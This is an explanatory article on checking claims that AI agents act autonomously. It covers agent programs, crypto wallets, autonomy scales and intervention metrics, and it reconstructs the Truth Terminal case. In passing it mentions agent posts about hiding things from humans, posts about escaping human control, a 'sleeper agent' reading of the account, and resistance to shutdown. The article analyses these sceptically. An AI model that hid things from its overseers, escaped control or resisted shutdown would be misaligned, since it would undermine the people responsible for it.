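# Measuring how autonomous self-described autonomous AI agents really are

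## What is claimed when an AI agent is called autonomous

An AI agent is a language model placed in a program that lets it take actions, such as posting messages or sending payments, over many steps. Since 2024 the makers of some agents have presented them to the public as acting on their own. These agents post under their own names, hold cryptocurrency and, according to their promoters, trade or earn it. Each agent has at least one person who wrote its instructions, pays for its computer and could switch it off. That person may also have suggested the posts, picked the good ones, approved the payments or kept the keys to the money.

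An AI agent's autonomy is the degree to which it takes the steps leading to an action without human intervention. An agent can be highly autonomous at one step and not at all at the next. For example, a model may write every word of a post that a person then picks from twenty drafts, or choose an investment that a person must sign for before it goes ahead. Calling an agent "autonomous" therefore means little without specifying the step, and public claims seldom include that detail.

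Researchers also have no widely accepted definition of an agent, according to *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how they define and test such systems. OpenAI calls agents "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition requires that the model direct its own process and use of tools. A program that books a restaurant table by following a fixed script could meet OpenAI's definition but would fail Anthropic's. The survey also cites work by Shome and colleagues, who watched people use agents and found that the users were unsure of their own role. Some misjudged when they had to take over, so even a user's honest account of how much an agent did alone can be wrong.

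### From text to action

A language model is a program, trained on a very large amount of text, that takes in text and produces more, such as an answer, a story or a piece of code. It cannot post messages or make payments by itself, so a second, ordinary program around it does that.

This program first combines the agent's configuration with anything new, such as replies to the agent's last post, into one text. The configuration is the standing instructions, personality files, tools and schedules that a person gives the agent in advance. The program then makes a model call, which means it sends the text to the model and gets text back. The output may include a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that names a tool and fills in the details, such as "post" with the wording, or "send" with an amount and an address. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the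 model again, until the output contains no tool calls or the program reaches a limit that somebody set.

The cycle needs a trigger, such as a message from a person or a heartbeat, a timer that wakes the agent at set intervals to decide whether to act. To post, the program also needs account credentials, such as a password or an access code from the social network. The network accepts posts from anyone with valid credentials, so if a person logs in and types a message, it appears under the agent's name and looks like all the others.

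The operator is the person or team that sets up an agent, runs it and can change or stop it. The host is whoever controls the computer on which the agent's program runs. A hobbyist who runs an agent on a home computer is both. Consumer products can divide these roles between the company and the customer. OpenAI, for example, sells a personal agent called a dot. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), a dot has its own cloud computer, and the user gives it a goal, connects the apps it needs and defines what it may do alone. OpenAI is therefore the host, and it shares the operator's job with the customer.

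### Wallets, keys and tokens

Some agents pay by card through a user's account, but those that promoters call autonomous mostly use cryptocurrency, because banks require an identified owner for every account. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone can create a cryptocurrency account and move funds without registration or identification. The transfers are also irreversible.

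A blockchain is a ledger of transactions that many computers keep in agreement with one another. Here, a wallet means an account on that ledger. It has a public address that anyone can send money to, and a private key, a secret number that authorises payments from the account.

Suppose an agent needs to pay an illustrator five dollars for a picture. Its wallet holds 20 USDC, a cryptocurrency whose issuer aims to keep each unit worth one dollar. The model outputs a tool call to send 5 USDC to the illustrator's address. The program writes the transaction and signs it with the private key. Only a holder of the key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it. The program then sends the signed transaction to the network, whose computers check the signature and the balance and add the payment to the ledger. The agent's wallet now holds 15 USDC, ignoring a small fee.

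If the operator had a copy of the key and made the same payment from a phone, the ledger entry would look the same. A valid signature shows that someone or something with the key signed, but not who decided to pay.

AI agents now make payments without a person approving each one. Wu's analysis for the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, *Where AI meets blockchain* (2026), describes language-model agents that swap tokens, lend money and use other blockchain services from wallets they control. Most work within limits that people set beforehand, such as a spending cap and a list of permitted actions, so they are autonomous in choosing payments but not in setting the limits. Wu also warns that attackers can extract an agent's private key or trick the agent into making a payment, and that nobody can recall the money afterwards.

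An agent token is a tradable cryptocurrency linked to an agent by name or promotion. Newcomers easily confuse it with the agent's own money. Many agent tokens are memecoins, which are built around a joke or an internet craze and carry no claim on the earnings of any business. Suppose somebody issues a million coins named after the agent that bought the picture, and they trade at one cent. If the agent's posts become famous and buyers push the price to ten cents, the market value of the coins rises from $10,000 to $100,000, but the agent's wallet still holds 15 USDC. The issuer need not even know the agent's operator. Reports that an agent "made" a fortune can rest entirely on the price of such a token.

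### The best-known cases

Truth Terminal is an account on X that Andy Ayrey, a researcher in New Zealand, set up in 2024 to publish posts written by a language model. The investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin that summer. In October someone else created a memecoin, Goatseus Maximus, which the account then promoted, and within weeks the press was writing about an AI millionaire.

In the same month, ai16z began as an investment fund whose promoters presented an AI agent modelled on Andreessen as its manager. Its developers released the underlying software, now called ElizaOS, so that others could build agents with it. Zerebro, also from late 2024, was an agent that posted on social media and released music and digital art. It also had a token. Disputes over what these projects had told buyers continued into 2026.

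Moltbook is a discussion site that opened in January 2026. Its rules let only AI agents post, but people could read the posts. Many of its agents ran on OpenClaw, a free program that people install on their own computers to give a language model access to their files, messages and accounts. Posts about consciousness, a new religion and hiding things from humans spread widely within days, and many readers took them as examples of what agents do when left alone.

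### Who gains from which answer

People spend money because of these claims. Someone who buys the token of an agent said to write its own posts is paying for that novelty, and doesn't get it if a comedian writes them. When an agent is said to trade, the buyer relies on two claims, that the agent makes the trades and that the trades make money. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets*, reviewed the public research on AI investing up to the end of August 2026. They found few audited records of trading with real money, and no general AI method shown to beat the market durably after accounting for costs and risk. They also don't count tool use as autonomy unless the system has documented delegated authority, so connecting an agent to an exchange isn't enough to make it autonomous by their definition.

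Researchers who cite a conversation between agents as evidence of how AI systems behave in groups also need to know that people did not write it, request it or select it from many less interesting ones. The question is even more pressing for people who have lost money, because they need to know whom to pursue. Wu thinks existing rules can assign responsibility when a company deploys an agent, but are hard to apply when the developer is anonymous, the program runs on computers in several countries and the payments cannot be reversed.

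The people who know most about how an agent works have reasons to describe it misleadingly. Promoters gain by overstating its autonomy, because the claim helps sell the token, subscription or software. Outsiders can rarely check such descriptions. Allen and colleagues remark that it is not uncommon for organisations to claim that they run one program when others suspect them of running a different one.

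An operator who faces blame also has a motive to present the agent as autonomous. If the agent chose to send the insulting message or buy the worthless coin, the operator looks like a bystander, or at worst careless. Wu's point about companies suggests that this defence should not help a named firm much with a regulator. It may still persuade the public, and it works better for an operator nobody can identify.

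The incentive to understate an agent's autonomy comes mostly from rules. An operator who fears that a regulator will restrict autonomous systems, or require a licence for them, gains by calling the agent a tool under human supervision, and can point to an approval button that someone presses without reading. Commercial barriers have a similar effect. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Amazon stops agents from buying on its site and that United Airlines will block them from booking tickets, so anyone who wants an agent to buy from them benefits if its orders look like a person's.

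The same operator can have reason to exaggerate an agent's independence when selling a token and to stress human control when answering a regulator. A statement about autonomy is therefore stronger evidence when it goes against the speaker's interest at the time, such as when a promoter with tokens to sell admits to choosing the agent's posts.

### Agents that spend money in late 2026

Agents that could spend money were a novelty found mainly in cryptocurrency until the autumn of 2026, when large companies began to offer personal agents that act through their users' own accounts. One of these is Meta's Muse, which can order groceries or call customer service for its user, according to ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026). On Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) on 21 October, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that more than 10 million people in the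 United States and Canada had set up Muse in a month and a half. About a quarter of them, or some 2.5 million people, used it on any given day. Shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase above $200. Meta intends to charge businesses a fee on transactions that Muse assists, so it has an interest in these numbers being large.

OpenAI launched Dots in September for subscribers paying at least $100 a month, and opened them to the $20 tier on 2 December (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Depending on which accounts the user has connected, Dots can browse, send email and make purchases without a new request each time.

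That independence is more limited where money is involved. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* promises an assistant that finds ways to help "before you ask". In one example, a dot notices a price cut on a television the user has already bought, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request "once you approve". Payments are controlled more strictly. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), which announced a way for agents to pay without seeing the user's card details, promotes a security check on every purchase as a selling point. Constantin explains that the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a fingerprint or face scan, and the system records what the user allowed. OpenAI expects that users will eventually hand over purchases entirely, within limits on amount, category or period. For now, a dot that buys through this wallet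 may find the product and fill the basket alone, but a person authorises the payment.

Orders that AI agents complete for shoppers have grown very fast, from almost nothing. *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a running count by the fraud-prevention company Forter, puts these orders over the Black Friday weekend at 197 times their level in the 2025 peak season. The average agent order was $218, against $98 for direct purchases. These figures cover only the merchants in Forter's network.

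AI agents still account for a tiny share of all shopping, and estimates of that share disagree. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) gives one order in 6,150, or about 0.016%. *美国黑五消费*, an article on American Black Friday spending by the Chinese business commentator 25号观察 (2026), gives 0.4% of online transactions, about 25 times as many, and 0.2% of their value. Those two figures are also hard to reconcile with Forter's averages. If agents placed 0.4% of orders and each was more than twice the usual size, their share of the value should be near 0.9%. The estimates probably cover different sets of shops and may count different things. According to 25号观察, more than 80% of agent orders go through merchants' ordinary web pages, where software has to distinguish agents from human customers. Together, the figures support only the conclusion that the share is well under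 1%.

Shoppers' own caution is consistent with this. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reported that 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, while 23% trusted it to handle transactions for them. For agents that pay from blockchain wallets, not even a disputed percentage is available. Wu found that the data needed to measure such activity barely exist.

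## Breaking a claim of autonomy into steps that can be checked

Suppose the agent that bought a picture for five dollars also runs an account on X. It has published 1,000 posts, and its operator calls it fully autonomous. An investigator can check this claim by picking one action, such as a post or a payment, and tracing it from where its goal came from to who could have prevented it. Nine steps cover most cases. A person may have acted at any of them, and their involvement would leave a different record at each step.

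### The nine steps behind one action

The goal usually comes from a person. The operator may have written "become the funniest account on X" in the standing instructions or typed a more recent request, and either would leave dated text. A model can also form its own goals, for instance by deciding that funny posts need pictures. To credit the system with that goal, an investigator needs a log that shows the idea in the model's output before it appears in anything a person supplied.

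The operator's configuration still influences the agent when nobody is at the keyboard. According to *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools built for agents, autonomy depends on how people configure the system, not on which tools it can reach. Depending on its settings, a programming agent may stop for permission before each command or finish a long job from a single prompt. The records to check are the instruction files, the permission settings and, if the operator kept one, a history of edits. A current copy alone is weak evidence, since the operator may have rewritten the file after the post in question.

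Something then has to wake the agent. If a person typed "post about the election", the log should contain that message. If the heartbeat woke it, the log should contain a timer event and no message. Another agent can also be the trigger. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) count an AI that requests another agent's services as that agent's user. This makes sense for software design, but an investigator has to trace the chain of requests back to a timer or a person.

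Once started, the program gets one or more drafts from the model. A person can write the text themselves, edit the model's version, or supply a prompt so detailed that the model does little more than polish the person's wording. The log of model calls records the inputs and outputs, and the company that serves the model may have a copy. If a published post matches no output word for word, someone or something changed it afterwards.

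Curation means that a person chooses which of an agent's outputs to publish or carry out. The rejected drafts are the natural record of this choice, but many operators have no reason to keep them. Unused drafts also don't prove that a person chose, because a program can select an output by a fixed rule or by calling a second model.

Approval is a person's consent to one particular action, such as the fingerprint that ChatGPT Wallet requires for a purchase. A good log records who consented, when, and how often that person refused. Refusals matter because they can turn approval into selection. Someone who turns down seven drafts and accepts the eighth has chosen one of eight. Feng and colleagues warn of rubber-stamping, where users who have stopped paying attention approve whatever appears. Two hundred consents, each given within a second of the request, suggest that the user was not reading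 the requests.

An agent needs credentials to act, and for a blockchain payment the credential is the private key. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes several ways to connect an agent to a wallet. In the riskiest one for a single agent, the agent constructs, signs and submits transactions without a person approving each in real time. Even then, the paper recommends that the agent never keep a long-lived key in its own memory or files, and that a separate signing process control the key, either inside a sealed area of a processor or in pieces that are never combined. The claim "the agent holds its own keys" therefore wouldn't describe a well-built system. More useful records are the signing process's rules, its log, and a list of the people who can change those rules or who have a copy of the key.

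Someone also put the 20 USDC into the wallet, and someone pays for the server and the model calls. Anyone can look up the wallet's incoming transfers, but the bills are often charged to a person's card. An operator who claims that an agent supports itself should be able to show both the transfers and the bills, because an agent that earns $30 a month doesn't support itself if it costs $200 a month to run.

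Unlike the other steps, the power to change or stop the agent may leave no trace in the logs, because an operator who could rewrite the instructions, swap the model, revoke the password or shut down the server may never do so. Checking this step therefore requires access lists, account ownership records and the server contract. Someone has this power over nearly every agent, unless its makers have set up the hardware to lock themselves out.

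### What the main definitions make of the same agent

Most researchers have instead proposed scales that give the whole agent one level. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, found no standard way to classify or measure degrees of autonomy. Their scale, which Lassiter and Bent trace to the levels used for self-driving cars, runs from a system that performs a single automated task to one that performs all tasks without oversight.

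Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user, so they rank agents by what the user still has to do. They illustrate this with one agent, keeping its model and tools the same throughout, and one request for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy.

At level 1 the user is an "operator", who does the planning and asks the agent for search terms or summaries. (This meaning is narrower than "the person or team that sets up and runs an agent".) At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who edits the agent's plan, does some of the tasks and can take over the rest at any time. At level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent asks for the user's preferences and feedback, but the user may be unable to edit its work directly. At level 4 the user is an approver, who hears from the agent only when it is stuck,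 lacks a password or needs sign-off for a consequential action. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can read an activity log and use an emergency off-switch.

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) ranks the role of the AI instead. Level 0 is no AI. Above it, the AI serves as a tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and finally "agent", which the paper equates with full autonomy. "Consultant" here means an AI that a person consults, whereas Feng and colleagues use the word for a person whom the AI consults.

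Both groups hold that a capable model need not be autonomous, because designers can choose a lower level of autonomy. They disagree about level 5, where Morris and colleagues expect a system to consult people at the right times, while Feng and colleagues give people no way to contribute. An agent that runs a shop alone for a month and then asks its owner one sensible question could reach level 5 on the first scale but not on the second. Morris and colleagues also listed autonomous personal assistants as "not yet unlocked". Personal agents such as Muse have since arrived, though how much they do alone still varies with the task and the user's settings.

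Allen and colleagues separate an agent's freedom to decide from its protection against shutdown, which neither scale does. They call the first "intelligence autonomy", the ability to act on perception, learning and experience instead of strictly following pre-programmed rules. The second, "execution autonomy", is resistance to tampering, censorship and shutdown, which is what people usually mean when they call a program on a blockchain autonomous. Modern agents have a good deal of intelligence autonomy, but an administrator can generally turn off their servers.

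Allen and colleagues made this distinction in response to companies that claim a crypto wallet lets an agent earn, spend and "survive" by itself. A wallet provides automation, meaning that the agent can trade and pay without a person approving each transaction. It doesn't make the agent more intelligent or harder to shut down. Conventional financial systems can provide the same automation, so a blockchain isn't necessary.

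In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) allow a user to set an agent's high-level goal but require the agent to remain "the primary locus of decision-making". They regard the many profit-seeking trading programs on financial exchanges as a society of trading firms, not of agents, because the programs rigidly execute strategies that people wrote. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of agents in commerce, also excludes fixed-rule traders from its definition of an autonomous financial agent, along with "co-pilot" systems that need a person's confirmation and chatbots that give advice but cannot transact.

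The table applies these definitions to four invented agents. The verdicts follow from the researchers' wording, and some are debatable.

| Invented agent | User's role (levels 1–5) | AI's role (levels 0–5) | Intelligence or execution autonomy | Main locus of decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes eight drafts of each post, from which a person picks one | 4, or arguably 1 | 2 to 4 | Intelligence, in the writing | Model for the wording, person for what appears |
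| Uses a language model to apply the operator's fixed trading rules, and signs alone | 5 | 1 | Neither, only automation | Operator |
| Chooses its own trades and signs alone, on the operator's server | 5 | 5 | Intelligence | Agent |
| Does the same, but asks the operator when unsure | 3 or 4 | 5 | Intelligence | Agent |

The definitions disagree most about the rule-following trader. It is at level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale because its user has nothing to do, yet its operator made every substantive decision. The curated account is hard to place because its user approves each post, which fits level 4, but Feng and colleagues also describe level 1 agents whose suggestions wait for the user's consent.

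People who disagree about what "autonomous" means could still agree on the steps. For example, a person set the trader's rules when configuring it, and nobody approved the individual trades. It is better to establish such facts before applying a definition, because a single autonomy level does not show which facts it is based on.

A level also describes an agent's design, so an agent can be rated level 5 even if its operator writes half its posts. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which an agent can operate. These would help people who worry about too much autonomy, but someone buying an agent's token needs assurance of a minimum level, which the certificates would not provide.

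The suggested test starts with no help from a user, then adds approvals, then advice, until the agent's success rate passes a chosen threshold. This would measure the least help the agent needs to succeed, but the operator of a public account can always give it more.

### Counting interventions

The simplest measure is the intervention rate, the share of an agent's actions in which a person prompted, selected, edited, approved or blocked something. It is most informative when calculated separately for each of the nine steps. If the operator of the 1,000-post account picked every post from a set of drafts and edited none, the rate is 0% for writing and 100% for selection.

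An agent can seem much more autonomous when human interventions are counted per move rather than per task. Lassiter and Bent give a formula for each, which they credit to Xu. One averages human intervention over tasks, and the other divides the number of interventions by the number of moves the agent made. Suppose an agent carries out ten tasks of 20 moves each, and a person approves one move in every task. People intervened in 100% of the tasks but only 5% of the moves. A promoter could truthfully advertise the agent as "95% autonomous" even though it finished no task without human approval.

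Adding up different kinds of intervention can mislead too. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervised Claude Code, the company's programming agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. New users let it run with no manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. As experience increased over that range, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent also rose, from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users had largely switched from checking in advance to stepping in when something went wrong. An investigator who counted only approvals would wrongly conclude that supervision was disappearing.

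Anthropic also estimated that 73% of the tool calls made by its business customers' agents had a human in the loop in some way. Claude classified the calls from the data Anthropic could see, which is incomplete even though Anthropic serves the model. Anthropic notes that a customer may have people review an agent's work later, out of its view, and that it cannot tell whether the trades some agents ordered took place.

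*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) introduces two measures that relate human intervention to task completion. Human-in-the-loop load is the total number of human interventions on the tasks that an agent completes successfully. TCR@k is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with at most k interventions each. For example, suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and completes 90: 20 with no intervention, 30 with one and 40 with more. Its TCR@0 is 20% and its TCR@1 is 50%. Its completion rate with unlimited help is 90%, but an operator who advertises only that figure conceals how much help the agent had.

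Kolluri and colleagues tested agents on simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. Their basic agent needed approval for every consequential action. Another version tracked which data came from trusted sources and requested approval only when an action would break a security rule. With o3-mini, an older OpenAI model, this reduced the approval load from 48.2 to 32.4 while the completion rate stayed the same. Their best design, which also planned its work around the security rules, completed 59.1% of tasks with no intervention, compared with 24.3% for the basic agent. The model was the same in each case, which supports the view that autonomy depends heavily on configuration.

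These figures count the approvals that the rules would have required, assuming a person would have given them. No people took part, so the figures measure how much supervision a design requires, not how much an operator supplied. The load also depends on how a designer bundles decisions. In one of Kolluri and colleagues' examples, an email lists ten jobs. A person can approve the ten actions one by one, or endorse the email once and let the agent do the rest, which cuts the load from ten to one even though the person has authorised the same work. Failed tasks don't count, so an agent that completes nothing has a load of zero, and the load therefore means little without the completion rate.

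### Measuring selection

An intervention rate counts choosing between two drafts the same as choosing among a hundred. Information theory allows a finer measure. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one of two drafts takes 1 bit, one of four takes 2 bits, and one of N takes log₂ N bits.

For each of the 1,000 posts on the invented account, the model wrote eight drafts and the operator picked one. The operator therefore discarded 7,000 drafts and contributed log₂ 8 = 3 bits per post, or 3,000 bits in total. The claim "the AI writes all its own posts" is still true, because the model wrote every word.

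The feed would still give a false picture of the model. Suppose one draft in eight is funny, and the operator posts a funny one whenever a batch of eight contains one. Without selection, about 125 of the 1,000 posts would be funny. The chance that a batch contains at least one funny draft is 1 − (7/8)⁸, or about 66%, so selection raises the number to about 656. Selection increases rare content by a larger factor. If one draft in a hundred mentions escaping human control and the operator posts one whenever it appears, the number of such posts rises from about 10 to about 77.

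An operator who chooses among N drafts contributes at most log₂ N bits per post. With eight drafts the maximum is 3 bits, but an operator who takes the first draft nine times in ten, and spreads the remaining picks evenly over the other seven, contributes only about 0.75. N must include every draft the operator saw, even those replaced when the operator asked for a new one. If nobody saved those drafts, N is unknown, and the operator's memory is the only evidence of it.

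Selection can also move the published posts away from what the model would have produced by itself. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, studied the size of this shift for a program that draws n independent drafts and keeps the one with the highest score. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and proved that it is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, where ln is the natural logarithm. Earlier researchers had treated this upper limit as the exact value.

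For eight drafts the limit is 1.20 in natural units, or 1.74 bits. Recording which of the eight drafts won takes 3 bits, but the limit is lower because part of that record is only the draft's position in the list, which has no effect on what readers see. The shift is smaller when the drafts resemble one another. For example, if a model can give only two answers, each half the time, picking the best draft shifts the output by less than 1 bit, however many drafts there are.

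The 1,000 posts therefore record 3,000 bits of choice but a shift of at most about 1,740 bits, if the operator's taste is consistent and the drafts are independent. Where published posts go back into the agent's input, earlier picks also influence later drafts, and neither figure includes that effect.

Prompting should be measured separately. In *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) calculate how improbable a text is for the model, in bits, with and without the person's prompt. The human share is the reduction due to the prompt, divided by the figure without it. If a post measures 200 bits without the prompt and 150 with it, the person contributed 50 of the 200 bits, or 25%.

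Xie and colleagues tested this on abstracts, news articles, patents and poems. The measured human share fell as expected when they gave the model less to work with, from a full text to polish down to only a title or subject. Human judges agreed with the measure about which text had the larger human contribution in 96% of 1,500 pairs, though the researchers had kept only pairs with a clear gap. The calculation requires the original prompt and the model's probabilities, which outsiders rarely have, but Xie and colleagues also offer a way to estimate the minimum human share from the text alone.

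The share of a post's information that comes from selection doesn't measure how much the selection matters. In the example, three bits of selection were only 1.5% of a 200-bit post, yet they multiplied the number of funny posts by five.

A yes-or-no decision on a payment carries at most 1 bit of information, and automatic approval carries none. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) defines the human share as the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once everything about the automated part is known, divided by the total uncertainty about the outcome. Suppose an agent recommends paying half of 100 invoices and rejecting the rest, and a person follows every recommendation. The recommendations predict the outcomes perfectly, so the human share is zero despite the person's 100 clicks. If the person's decisions had nothing to do with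 the recommendations, the share would be 100%. The model assumes a process that stays stable over time, and because it averages over many cases, a single refusal that stopped a theft would barely change the result.

### A record sheet for any claim

The sheet below covers one kind of action, such as posting or making payments, over a stated period. An agent that does both needs two sheets, because the operator may approve every payment but never look at a post.

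The finding for each step is "person", "system", "both" or "unknown". A lack of evidence that a person was involved is not enough to change "unknown" to "system". The count is the number of actions in which a person intervened at that step, out of all the actions examined. For selection, it also includes N, the number of drafts per action. Goals, configuration, funding and control often apply to many actions at once, so a date and a name are more useful for those steps than a rate. The final column should name whoever controls the evidence, because an operator can edit a log on their own computer but not a bank's records.

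| Step | Question | Finding | Count, or date and name | Evidence and who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Who or what decided the aim of this action? | | | |
| Configuration | Who wrote the instructions, tools, limits and schedule in force at the time? | | | |
| Trigger | What started this run of the agent? | | | |
| Candidate outputs | Who or what wrote the drafts, and from what prompt? | | | |
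| Selection | Who or what chose among them, and from how many? | | | |
| Approval | Did a person have to consent, and did that person ever refuse? | | | |
| Execution | Whose credentials carried out the action, and who else could use them? | | | |
| Funding | Who supplied the money spent, and who pays the running costs? | | | |
| Power to change or stop | Who could have altered or halted the agent at the time? | | | |

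## Reconstructing how one account was run: Truth Terminal

Almost everything the public knows about how Truth Terminal worked comes from its maker, Andy Ayrey. He commented on it repeatedly while traders were putting a lot of money into a token it had endorsed, and readers can compare his comments with the account's dated posts and its wallets. These sources are enough to fill in much of the record sheet, although several of his statements are hard to reconcile with each other.

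### From a chat experiment to a foundation

The account grew out of an earlier project, Infinite Backrooms. According to Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel*, Ayrey opened this website on 19 March 2024, and on it two copies of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus model talked to each other endlessly. His script told them to explore their dreams and promised that he would step in if things became dangerous. He never did, according to *Truth Terminal*, a reconstruction of events posted on the discussion site LessWrong. In some conversations the models invented a mock religion around "goatse", an obscene picture that people have shared online as a prank since about 2000. Ayrey picked out these conversations and, with another copy of Claude, wrote a paper about religions invented by AI.

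He then fine-tuned Llama 70B, a freely downloadable model from Meta with 70 billion adjustable numbers. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on chosen texts, so that it picks up their subjects and style. The *Truth Terminal* reconstruction puts the training material at about 500 of the strangest Backrooms conversations plus the paper. In *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, Agnew quotes Ayrey's figure of "maybe 500 megabytes". These descriptions can't both be complete, because 500 megabytes across 500 conversations would make each one about a million characters long, more than most novels. Some of the other training text may have been Ayrey's own writing. He told Agnew that the training text was "a sort of corruption of my chat box", and that the model began by talking to him the way he talks.

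The version of the model is also uncertain. Both the reconstruction and DL News' *Marc Andreessen distances himself from obscene memecoin GOAT after $300m surge* name Llama 3.1, which Meta released on 23 July 2024, five weeks after the account started posting. Either Ayrey changed the model during the summer or these reports are wrong about which version the account used in June.

The account's first post on X, on 17 June, was "hello I am online and ready to dispense truths", according to Know Your Meme, an encyclopedia of internet jokes. The model posted by issuing the command "twitter post", followed by the text of the post. One log in the reconstruction also contains part of the standing text given to the model, including a warning that it sometimes gets stuck on one thread of thought and an instruction to always return to Twitter.

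For the first few weeks the posts were general musings and jokes. The reconstruction dates the first mention of goatse to 8 July, three days after the account announced that it would get its information from the message board 4chan. It treats this as the work of a "sleeper agent", a model with a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. Ayrey had trained the model on a paper about goatse, so a simpler explanation is that the subject eventually came up.

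On the same day, Marc Andreessen posted "FREE @truth_terminal". Ayrey had recently published an image of what the model said it would do with $5 million. In the exchange that followed, the account asked for its own computer, $10,000 to $15,000 for "AI tunings" and $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security", and it announced a plan to launch a token, as International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* reported. It also asked for a stipend for its creator. Andreessen agreed and sent 0.866 bitcoin, then worth about $50,000, to an address the account had posted. Ettinger, in *Is an AI that developed its own meme-based religion about to become…*, found that somebody then moved most of the money through a series of other wallets. He could not tell whether the agent had any connection to the wallet.

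The token arrived three months later. The reconstruction gives the sequence to the minute:

- At 10:11 pm on 10 October, the account posted about an imaginary species, "Goatseus Maximus".
- At 11:17 pm, a user on X pointed the account to a new cryptocurrency of that name, with the ticker GOAT.
- At 1:16 am, Ayrey asked the account whether it endorsed the token and would buy some.
- At 1:28 am, the account endorsed it.

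GOAT's market value passed $500 million in little more than a week, according to *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024). Much of the attention came from a widely shared post on 15 October that said Andreessen had sent bitcoin to an AI agent "to help it escape into the wild" and that the agent had "spawned" a cryptocurrency worth $150 million. DL News reported that the token doubled by the end of that day, as people misread the post and spread the claim that a chatbot had created its own coin. By 29 October, The Donut's *How a bot created a new “meme religion”* (2024) was calling Truth Terminal "the first known autonomous AI millionaire in history".

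Meanwhile, Ayrey changed who looked after the money. CoinGape's *GOAT Price At Risk?* reported that he announced on 27 November that he was moving all the funds to a "globally distributed multisig", a wallet that pays out only when several key holders sign. By early 2025 he had set up a foundation to hold the account's wallets and intellectual property.

### Who did what

**Goal and configuration.** Ayrey chose the training texts, and the standing text pushed the model towards posting, so a person set the configuration. The goals had mixed origins. The goatse religion first appeared in Claude's output, but Ayrey had selected the idea, written it up and trained the model on it by the time Truth Terminal promoted it. The goal of launching a token is more plausibly the model's own, since the account announced such a plan in July, before GOAT existed. Attributing it to the model would still require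 checking that week's prompts to rule out that somebody suggested it.

**Trigger.** What started a typical run is unknown. A timer, an incoming reply or Ayrey himself could have done it. For the post that mattered most, the trigger is fairly clear. Nearly two hours passed between the stranger's message about GOAT and Ayrey's question, and the endorsement came 12 minutes after the question. That order doesn't prove that the account would otherwise have ignored the token, but it makes Ayrey's question the likeliest cause. His own short version of events, which DL News quotes, skips this step: "Someone else did and tagged ToT which then endorsed it." (ToT is Terminal of Truths, another name for the account.)

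The evidence favours the model as the writer of the account's posts. On 20 October the account misspelled "groups" as "grouops", and traders who took this as proof of a human typist sold their GOAT. The price fell by nearly 60%, to $0.21, according to The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token*. Ayrey replied that the model's spelling gets worse the longer it reads Twitter, because it starts to imitate what it has read. Language models do behave this way, and a person posing as a machine could use a spellchecker, so the typo is poor evidence either way. The log in the reconstruction is better evidence because it matches one published post to a command that the model wrote, but the public has only Ayrey's word for the other posts.

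**Selection and approval.** Here the statements conflict.

| When | Who | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-October 2024 | Ayrey, in DL News | He controls the account and watches its posts in case he must "stop it from saying something racist". He has deleted two, both showing the goatse picture. |
| Mid-October 2024 | Ayrey, in Ettinger | He has the log-ins but does not post. He monitors the bot in real time, to reinforce its learning. |
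| About 21 October 2024 | Ayrey, in The Defiant | The model "writes all of its own tweets. I do not inject messaging into its prompting." |
| Late October 2024 | Blockworks | The AI writes the posts, and Ayrey approves them before they appear. |
| Undated, after the launch of GOAT | Ayrey, in Agnew | "I select branches on this, find the salient parts and create completions." |

The claim that the model writes its own tweets concerns drafting, so it doesn't conflict with Blockworks' report of approval or with what Ayrey told Agnew. His statement about prompting is harder to defend, because ten days earlier he had publicly asked the account about GOAT, and it replied with the endorsement. He may have meant only that he gave the model no hidden instructions, but a public question from the operator is still a human prompt.

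The remaining disagreement is about whether posts were reviewed before or after they went live. Watching a live account and deleting two posts afterwards is lighter supervision than approving each post in advance. The deletions suggest the lighter kind, since someone who had approved the goatse pictures in advance would have had little reason to delete them later, unless he changed his mind. Blockworks doesn't explain how it knew about the approvals.

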